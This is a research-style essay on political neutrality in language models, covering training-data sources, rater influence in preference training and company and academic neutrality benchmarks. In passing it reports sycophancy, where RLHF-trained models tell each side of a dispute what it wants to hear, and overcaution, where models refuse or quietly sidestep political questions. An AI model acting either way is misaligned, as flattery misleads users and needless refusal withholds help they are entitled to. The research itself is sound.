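State media can afford to offer their articles for free, while many independent newspapers depend on subscriptions and put theirs behind a paywall. Publishers can also bar the programs that collect text for AI companies, usually through a robots.txt file, which lists what these crawlers may copy. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites that had this file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The reputable sites had also been tightening their restrictions rapidly since 2023.

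When independent newspapers block crawlers, propaganda makes up a larger share of the training text, even if the amount of propaganda published stays the same. Suppose a crawler finds twelve articles on a pension law, two of them from the ministry's news service. If independent papers then block access to six of the others, the official share rises from one in six to one in three. The effect should be strongest for recent events, because older collections still contain articles that publishers now keep from crawlers.

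Copyright law can also limit which texts models are trained on. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Western models handled questions about Taiwan's sovereignty worse in Chinese than in English, although DeepSeek was the only model tested with a statistically significant gap. It suggests that training sets contain little Taiwanese writing because Taiwan's copyright law is strict and little Taiwanese text is online. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that mainland terms outnumber Taiwanese ones in large text collections, and that models often use the mainland term even when the user writes in the traditional characters customary in Taiwan. The Chinese text in training sets therefore comes mostly from the mainland, where the Communist Party's rules apply.

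Paywalls also affect chatbots that search the web before answering. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that such chatbots often send users to state media because those sites are free, and cites a survey in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that models readily covered stories from Canadian newspapers with paywalls, usually because a free outlet had the same story. That works where many outlets compete, but if the only free report of a story comes from the government, a search will find the government's version.

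These studies measure which sources can be copied or found, but not how much models' answers change as a result. Missing sources may also weaken the neutrality norms that models learn. Newspapers that charge for access employ many of the reporters who attribute claims and ask the other side for comment, so a model trained without those papers would learn from fewer examples of that work, whether or not its stance changed.

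### Left and right in open training data

Official text is one part of the training mix, and researchers have begun to measure the ordinary politics of the rest. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six English training sets behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

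| Training set | Used for | Share that leans left or right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 4.5 |

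Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. RefinedWeb comes from an institute in Abu Dhabi, but its balance is similar to the others', presumably because it draws on the same English-language web. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the models' positions with those in their training text on eight issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. They asked each model about 239 statements from European voting guides, wording each statement in many ways. The models tended to support what their training text supported, with an average correlation of 0.88. OLMo 3 already showed this pattern before post-training.

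This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each figure is based on only eight issues, and the four pretraining sets agree with one another more closely (0.96 on average) than the models agree with them. A model would therefore correlate strongly with a pretraining set it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation. The experiment with Llama 2 is better evidence that training text changes a model's answers, though it concerns a much narrower subject.

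Models also learn values from the example answers that developers train them on after pretraining. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through post-training and found that these examples set a strong tendency that lasted through the later stages. Training on widely used sets of preferred and rejected answers then changed little, unless the researchers deliberately widened the difference in values between the two. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further training quickly erases behaviour learned in post-training, while behaviour from pretraining is much more robust. Pretraining text therefore seems to be the main source of a model's stance on subjects that the examples barely cover, such as the government of Turkmenistan when discussed in Turkmen. The examples may matter more for the usual form of an answer, since they show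 the model what an answer should look like.

### Changes in stance and in form

Waight and colleagues print the Llama 2 copies' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The version without extra pretraining answered yes and cited the concentration of power in the central government. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China's system as one that "fully reflects people's democracy". The copy trained on other state-controlled news also answered no, but called the system a hybrid. The copy trained on ordinary web text still answered yes.

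The scripted news changed the form of the answer as well as its stance. The original model supported its verdict with a claim about who holds power, whereas the copy stated the Party's description of the system as fact. The copy's answer resembles the official reply to the pension question, except that the reply names the finance ministry as its source. None of the four versions mentioned that people disagree about the matter.

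Form and stance are easier to tell apart in the answers to a question about whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. All four versions of the model said yes, but they differed in whether they included criticism. The original model added "to a certain extent". The copy trained on scripted news dropped that reservation and praised the government's strict oversight of voting, while the copy trained on other state-controlled news listed problems, including that candidates need government approval. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a model can learn to mention the other side even from state-controlled newspapers.

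Scripted news changed the copy's answers about other countries much less than its answers about China. Both should have become more favourable if the copy had learned to trust every government's account of itself. Several commercial models were kinder to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, but neither language was clearly more favourable to Britain or the United States. These results look more like Beijing's view of the world than a general respect for official sources. However, a norm of following Beijing's account would produce the same results, and comparing only how favourable the answers are can't distinguish that norm from Beijing's view of the world.

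The classification by Ceron and colleagues has a similar limit. Most of their "neutral" documents are not about politics, and a balanced report on pensions would fall into the same category as a recipe. To study norms, a researcher could count how often political documents attribute claims, quote opponents or check figures, and then see whether a model trained on them does the same.

Models learn word for word some of the stock phrases that publishers use to distance themselves from what they publish. Commercial models completed ordinary web phrases from memory, including notices on Chinese websites that reprinting an article does not mean endorsing its views. Tuchman would have recognised the purpose of these notices, which protect the publisher but don't help readers judge whether the article is fair.

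## What models take from the people who rate their answers

A pretrained model can write a ministry's version of a pension dispute, the protesters' version, or both, and raters help to decide which of these users see. Few raters set out to define neutrality, but training teaches the model to follow their choices. It matters who the raters are because a preference held by a modest majority of them can become an almost invariable rule in the model.

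### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose a developer shows raters two answers to the pension question. Answer A sets out both sides, while answer B says that the projections support the government for the first ten years. The developer then trains a reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes how developers use it:

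P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A's score is higher by 1.

In this invented case, 80 per cent of the raters come from country X, where 70 per cent prefer the two-sided answer. The other 20 per cent come from country Y, where 30 per cent prefer it. Across both countries, 62 per cent of raters prefer the two-sided answer (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and the reward gap that produces this share is about 0.49.

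Next, the developer trains the main model to write answers that score well, minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model might learn to write strange texts that the reward model overrates. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the result that this training approximates, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of the two-sided answer grow by a factor of exp(4.9), or about 134. A model that began by giving each answer half the time ends up giving the two-sided one about 99 per cent of the time. Users in Y get it just as often, although 70 per cent of the raters there preferred the other answer.

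Changing only the mix of raters gives very different models:

| Raters from X | Raters who prefer the two-sided answer | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 38% | −0.49 | under 1% |

The penalty weight affects the result as much as the raters' choices do. At a weight of 1, the model in the first row would give the two-sided answer 62 per cent of the time, as often as raters chose it. The result also depends on how often the original model gave two-sided answers. If it gave them only 1 per cent of the time, the training in the first row would raise that to about 57 per cent.

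Real training differs from this example because a reward model has to generalise from many different questions, and developers usually stop before the model reaches the theoretical result. The example also assumes that the reward model can't distinguish users in X from users in Y. If raters in Y all worked in their own language, the reward model could learn separate preferences for answers in that language.

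### Who rates, and by what instructions

The large AI companies publish little about their raters, and the best-known details are several years old. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarise earlier research in which Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up about half of OpenAI's raters, while Anthropic's were largely white. For GPT-3, OpenAI selected raters who tended to agree with one another, and they agreed 76 per cent of the time. Anthropic looked for good writers instead, and its raters agreed 63 per cent of the time. Selecting for agreement gives more consistent data, but it can exclude people with a different idea of a fair answer.

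The groups of raters could be very small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection from Anthropic's early work contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people.

Raters work from instructions, so their nationality is a weak guide to the neutrality norm they pass on. Someone in Manila who follows a Californian company's manual may teach a model more about California than about the Philippines. The manuals are mostly secret, but a few have leaked. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI, a firm whose contractors help train models such as Claude. The document, last updated in July 2024, covers subjects such as hate speech, violence and medical advice.

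xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation recounted by CBS News. It also told them that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. That last rule is close to British due impartiality, and a rater who followed it would mark down a two-sided answer about pensions if one side's figures were plainly wrong. But the instruction to look for "woke ideology" directs raters' attention to the faults of one political camp. xAI ran a separate project on what it called "political neutrality", according to BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a reprint of Business Insider's reporting.

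### Signs of the raters in early models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans who had answered the same 1,498 survey questions. For each question they recorded the probability that a model gave to each multiple-choice option, and measured how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares an OpenAI model that had only been through pretraining with a later one trained on human feedback:

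| Group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model's scores fell for every group in the table. They fell least for liberals and the well-off, the two groups it matched best, and people often cite the study for that match. On most questions, the model put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, and no real group is that united. The invented pension example, in which training turned a 62 per cent majority into near-unanimity, shows how this can happen.

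Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups the OpenAI models matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, an earlier model. Many of those raters were young and college-educated. The researchers warned that they could not infer the make-up of the actual workforce, because OpenAI had not published its production data. Two of their other results also count against explaining the models' opinions by raters alone. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed much like the models trained without human feedback, so such feedback doesn't always move a model towards liberals' opinions. Almost none of the InstructGPT raters were over 65, but models trained without human feedback also matched older Americans poorly.

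These scores describe the models' stances. Developers had encouraged such models not to take sides on contentious issues, but the multiple-choice format mostly hid this, and the models refused to answer only 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

Elle tested seven open reward models directly, rather than the finished language models, by having each one score every possible answer to a survey question. The seven largely rewarded the same groups' opinions (an average rank correlation of 0.67). Their scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, almost the reverse of the pattern in the OpenAI models. The method may partly explain this, because similar reward scores for different answers translate into evenly spread opinions, which resemble those of a divided group. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that human ratings always reflect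 the views of educated liberals.

The same reward models differed sharply over when to withhold judgement, which is closer to a neutrality norm. In one test, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without further evidence, the right answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model, Beaver, never gave its top score to such an answer anywhere in the test, so training a model on its scores would teach that model to name a culprit. A smaller reward model, Pythia 1B, tended to prefer answers that withheld judgement.

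Some of these differences come from pretraining, because developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model, which already has leanings before raters influence it. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human choices. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". In their own experiments, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap between the two families substantially. Another pair, trained by a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

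### Democratic and Republican feedback

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the raters by training pairs of copies of the same model that differed only in whose feedback they received. They used models from three families. In each pair, one copy learned from simulated feedback that was 90 per cent Democratic and 10 per cent Republican, and the other from the reverse. The simulated users preferred whichever answer had the most support in their party in real surveys. The training method, direct preference optimisation, learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

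The researchers then gave each pair of copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two Qwen copies chose different answers on 40.9 per cent of them, compared with 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS and 12.1 per cent for Mistral. In all five runs for each family, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. Qwen's copies differed almost as much on subjects the researchers had removed from the training, such as foreign policy. In the other two families, the political lean carried over to new subjects less consistently.

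The size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial models, because a split of 90 to 10 is extreme and gentler training produced differences of only 3 to 4 per cent in the two families tested. Some of the divergence may also be due to chance, since there were no pairs trained on identical feedback for comparison. Chance is much less likely to explain why the differences were consistently in the same direction.

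Companies could prevent most of this drift by pooling their feedback. In a smaller test with a single run per condition, divergence fell from 31.9 per cent with separate audiences to 3.8 per cent when both copies learned from the general population. But a company can pool only the feedback it has. In a related experiment that Törnberg and colleagues cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company learned mainly from its own users, chatbots could become something like party newspapers that don't declare their allegiance.

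The simulated feedback was about which option to choose, and every training answer had to choose one. The experiment therefore shows that raters can change a model's stance, but not whether Democrats and Republicans would teach different norms.

A politically balanced group of raters could still teach a model a bad norm. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), raters may favour answers that agree with the view expressed in the question. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, even from data that cover both sides of an issue equally. A language model trained with it would tell supporters of a pension law that the law saves money and tell protesters that it doesn't.

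### Raters from many countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models, often about values or controversies, and to rate the replies. Participants had no guidelines on what made a good answer, so they had to apply their own standards. The rankings changed with the raters' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B was seven lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven higher in Africa. Samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings, which is a reason to distrust preferences drawn from a small workforce. No choice of raters would have suited everyone, since even the model that Americans picked most often was their favourite only 45 per cent of the time when they saw it beside others.

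PRISM also contains some rare evidence about norms. Phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's rating, and outright refusals lowered it further. Ratings alone would therefore make a model less likely to decline the pension question, so models that do decline probably learned to do so from their makers' rules. Longer answers scored higher, even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this bias towards length among the common errors in preference data. A two-sided answer usually takes more words than a verdict or a refusal, so it may score higher partly because it looks thorough. These effects are small, since all the style features together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. They are also averages over all participants, so they can't show whether Kenyans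 and Americans dislike refusals equally.

Raters can reward only the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among a model's default answer and three prepared ones: two reflecting opposite values, such as secular and traditional, and one balanced between them. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and individualist, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four answers from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that put security before self-expression.

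Training on such narrow sets hardly moved a model towards any of the values tested. Zhang and colleagues then asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values. Models trained on those answers expressed the chosen value better than the originals did in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Narrow sets like these probably explain why *Value Drifts* found that widely used preference data changed models' values so little. If all four answers to the pension question are two-sided, raters in Abu Dhabi and Boston will teach the same norm, whatever they believe about fairness.

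Each set of answers included a balanced one, so the survey could have measured a neutrality norm directly by counting how often people in each country picked it. Instead, the main analysis gave a secular choice 1 point, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and averaged them. Someone who always chose the balanced answer therefore gets the same 0.5 as someone who split evenly between secular and traditional answers.

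The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the same five countries. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country collection, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. PRISM itself acknowledges that its sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

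Wider recruitment won't help much if the ratings are careless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often rate answers without having a real opinion, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Raters who were guessing could easily account for the margin in a pooled share of 62 per cent, like the one in the pension example.

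### From English to other languages

A company that collects most of its ratings in English may also change its model's answers in German or Italian. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested this with two small models, one from Microsoft and one from Meta. Weeber and her co-authors used statements from English-language party manifestos to make two training sets of 20,000 examples each. One set always marked the left-wing reply as preferred, and the other the right-wing reply. Training in English alone shifted the models' positions in the intended direction by almost the same amount in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The shift to the right was larger because the models had started on the left.

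The preferences came from manifestos rather than from raters. But the training used pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as training on ratings does, and there is little reason to think that people's preferences would affect a model only in the language it was trained on them in. They might have less effect in Chinese or Turkmen, which are further from English and which the experiment did not cover. The experiment also tested only stance, by having the models agree or disagree with statements or write summaries that were meant to be opinionated. It did not test whether a habit of giving both sides spreads as evenly from English to German.

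### When models do the rating

Developers now leave much of the rating to other models, which apply a written manual. This probably makes the raters' backgrounds irrelevant for many answers, but when a model follows a rule consistently, whoever wrote the rule has more power over the result than any group of raters had. In the pension example, disagreement among human raters kept the reward gap at 0.49. A model that followed a rule in favour of two-sided answers and chose them 95 per cent of the time would produce a gap of 2.94, six times as large.

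People still influence the judging model. It learned to answer questions partly from earlier human ratings, and its makers usually check its verdicts against human ones. Zhang and colleagues accepted GPT-4o as a judge of values after it agreed with human labels in 80 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the value. The people who supply those labels decide what counts as a correct judgement. Even with written rules, the hardest cases require judgement. xAI's tutors had to avoid false claims that both sides have merit, but a person or a model still has to decide whether a given claim of that kind is false.

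Users have also become raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains future reward models on these choices. These users far outnumber any hired workforce and have no manual to follow, so each applies their own idea of a fair answer.

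## How companies and researchers define and test neutrality

A company that tests its model for neutrality has to write down a definition, whereas a user can pick the better of two replies without explaining what makes it fair. Most companies' definitions resemble the rules of American newspapers, with some British due impartiality. Researchers have also tried starting from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the judgement of experienced editors and the approval of people who disagree with each other.

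### OpenAI's default of objectivity

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI announced the latest version, which arranges the rules around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remains the default, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model must not guess which one they would like. The values include respect for people's freedom to form their own views, which is close to the reason Schudson gave for American reporters' reticence.

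Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The pension question is difficult because somebody has to decide when a budget projection is reliable enough to state as fact.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains how the company turned its default into a score. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes over matters such as parenting. GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

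- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

An American newspaper editor would recognise most of this list. The rule against refusals goes further and resembles the old Fairness Doctrine. Of the four replies to the pension question, the refusal and the official account would probably lose marks, and the two-sided reply is the safest. The reply based on projections would do well only if the grader decided that the evidence left no other legitimate view.

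GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Angry liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote did not score zero, so a small score is hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's answers to political questions are biased.

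### Equal help for both sides

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people of every political persuasion. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. It should not pretend that a question is open when the evidence is clear. The default follows the American tradition of reticence, and the rule against false openness is close to what the word "due" adds to the British standard of "due impartiality".

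Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, compares a model's answers to paired prompts. Each pair makes the same request from opposite sides of American politics, such as asking for one essay in favour of the Democratic position on healthcare and another in favour of the Republican one. A Claude model judges whether the two answers engage with the requests equally well. It also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

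Under this definition, a one-sided essay can be neutral if the model would write an equally good one for the other side. An opinion-page editor works similarly, improving a socialist's column and a conservative's with equal care. The method can expose a difference that neither answer would reveal alone, such as a confident essay for one party and a hesitant one for the other. It works less well when the evidence is uneven. If every projection shows that the pension law saves money at first, an honest essay denying this will be weaker than one affirming it, and a grader could mistake the difference for bias.

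Graders can also disagree about what counts as equal help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. The results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as neutral even though one answer, while sounding helpful and neutral, politely avoided doing what the user had asked.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Meta also reported that the share of unequal refusals, where the model answers one side but not the other, was below 1 per cent. By that measure Llama 4 was almost perfectly fair, but it came last in Anthropic's comparison. Both results can be right, because a model may answer both sides and still write better answers for one of them.

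xAI publishes some of Grok's standing instructions. In July 2025 they told the model to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. The last of these puts evidence ahead of balance, while the suspicion of the media has no counterpart in the journalistic traditions. Google's overview of its Gemini app promises several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user requests one. In 2024 Google also had Gemini decline many questions about elections, which would count as a fault in OpenAI's test. Stray and colleagues list political tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but none by Google or xAI.

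### Coverage in proportion to published sources

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent all the significant views in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. It doesn't matter how many Wikipedia editors or members of the public hold a view. The policy is closer to British due impartiality than to equal time, because a view with little support in the sources gets little or no space. An article on the pension law would give the most space to the arguments that economists and newspapers discuss most. Editors would state uncontested figures as fact and attribute contested ones to their sources.

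The rule spares editors from judging the arguments, but they still have to decide which sources are reliable. It also reproduces whatever the sources have in common, including any shared bias. Rosengren raised this problem about Westerståhl's method, which compared news outlets only with one another. The problem is worse where the government controls most of what gets published.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* applied a definition based on this policy to 1,394 pairs of English articles about politicians from many countries who had served in government. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent for Wikipedia's. Even Grok, which writes Grokipedia, rated it slightly less neutral than Wikipedia.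 Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia slightly favoured those from parties that support LGBT equality.

The judges' ratings of bias varied widely. DeepSeek rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25 per cent neutral. The judges' ratings matched exactly in about 24 per cent of cases, though they were within one point of each other in 88 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.40. Someone could therefore present an encyclopedia as neutral by choosing a favourable judge, without changing the definition of neutrality.

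The definition had surprisingly little influence. When the researchers removed it from the prompt and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. They reasonably took this as a sign that the definition had not tilted the result towards Wikipedia. The test also suggests that the ratings reflected an idea of neutrality the models already had. That idea may well come from Wikipedia, which most training sets include. If so, the models were mostly applying the same rule with different strictness.

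### Editors' rules in NewsBench

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models as graders and set their own criteria for a good answer. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that a company can't credibly evaluate its own models, however careful it is. Their organisation, Forum AI, bases its tests on the judgement of outside experts instead.

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former officials about how they judge political information. The researchers turned the interviewees' reasoning into a flowchart that first sorts questions by type. If a question contains a false or loaded premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If it concerns values, the model should balance the positions. If the user asks for a particular task, the model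 should do it faithfully. The pension question is partly factual and partly about values, so the same reply might pass or fail depending on how the judge classified the question.

Experts who applied these rules independently agreed well about neutrality (an alpha of 0.72) but much less about whether individual claims were true (0.39). Most of the disagreement about truth concerned how strict to be, for example whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" held a certain view. This is consistent with Tuchman's argument that reporters rely on procedures because truth is so hard to demonstrate. The high agreement about neutrality shows that the experts understood the rules in the same way, but it can't show that these are the right rules.

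An AI judge calibrated on the experts' verdicts then graded four models' answers to 3,135 prompts. The third column below gives the balance among the failures that leaned clearly left or right:

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Direction of the failures | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right | 58.9% |
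| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate but only third on neutrality, so a model that gets its facts right may still frame them unfairly. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too low, because the judge tended to reject claims that experts had accepted. The neutrality judge ran on a Claude model, which may have helped Claude, though the judge agreed closely with the experts on answers it had not seen before.

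NewsBench also marks down answers that cite state-controlled media. Its rules put Al Jazeera in that category with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but exempt the BBC and Deutsche Welle as editorially independent. El-Nawawy and Iskandar would probably have contested this, since they admired Al Jazeera for holding Arab governments to account. A chatbot that followed the rule would treat Al Jazeera's report on the pension law as a worse source than the BBC's, even if the two were identical. Forum AI keeps its prompts secret so that companies can't train for the test. It also keeps the full flowcharts secret, so outsiders can't examine what other distinctions the experts made.

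### The answer both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues draw on the practice of mediators to argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people on both sides of a conflict. They therefore define a neutral answer entirely by how people receive it, and set no rules for how to write it.

Suppose that supporters and opponents of a policy score every possible answer to a question. First, discard any answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Then choose the answer on the frontier that the two sides approve of most equally. In symbols, for a prompt x:

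y* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Here P(x) is the frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues call the chosen answer the point of maximum equal approval.

To test the definition, they took 200 real questions and comments from Reddit on 20 American disputes, such as abortion and gun control. They collected the usual answers of five models and had GPT write three more: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. These are the average approval scores across all the issues:

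| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Equal approval is not enough. The two sides liked Grok's default answers almost equally, for example, but both preferred the balanced answers. The other four models' default answers appealed more to liberals. The balanced answer came closest to the ideal on 12 of the 20 issues, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 points on average.

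On average, participants rated the balanced answer less than 10 points below one that took their side. The gap was larger for conservatives on abortion (26 points) and for liberals on cutting police budgets (14 points). Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote that school vouchers had no place and that there were not two sides to consider.

An older American study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, measured only whether users saw a political slant in the answers. A refusal to answer can score well on that measure because it favours nobody, but it would score badly on maximum equal approval if neither side was satisfied with it, which seems likely.

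The most serious objection is that people can approve of an answer that misleads them. Stray and colleagues expect approval to favour accuracy, because each side will object to the other's false arguments, but they say this still needs testing. They reject an AI that never persuades anybody, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Yet scoring answers by approval could also favour leaving such facts out. A projection that counts against the pension protesters' case, for example, might lose more approval among them than it gains among the law's supporters. The study avoided this problem by choosing disputes about values.

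Treating the sides equally may also favour whichever is already more powerful. Stray and colleagues reply that their method protects minorities because a small group's approval counts as much as a large one's, but this helps only groups that qualify as a side. They suggest deciding which groups qualify by size. If an answer has room for three positions, any group with a common view and at least a third of the population deserves one of them. Wikipedia counts published sources instead, which can give the opposite result. Young workers who object to paying for the pension law may be numerous but publish little, so they would qualify under the first rule but perhaps not under Wikipedia's. A technical objection from a few hundred economists would not qualify under the first rule but might under Wikipedia's.

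The definition doesn't specify what form an answer should take, so it could lead to different neutrality norms in different countries. The American participants mostly preferred two short paragraphs, one for each side. If both camps in another country trusted a sober official account more, that account would be the neutral answer there. All the participants lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether such a country exists.

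### American prompts and European parties

The companies' own tests largely treat balance between the American left and right as the working standard. Stray and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all consider only the American contrast between liberals and conservatives. Even in the United States, that contrast fits people's opinions only roughly. In Stray and colleagues' survey, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it.

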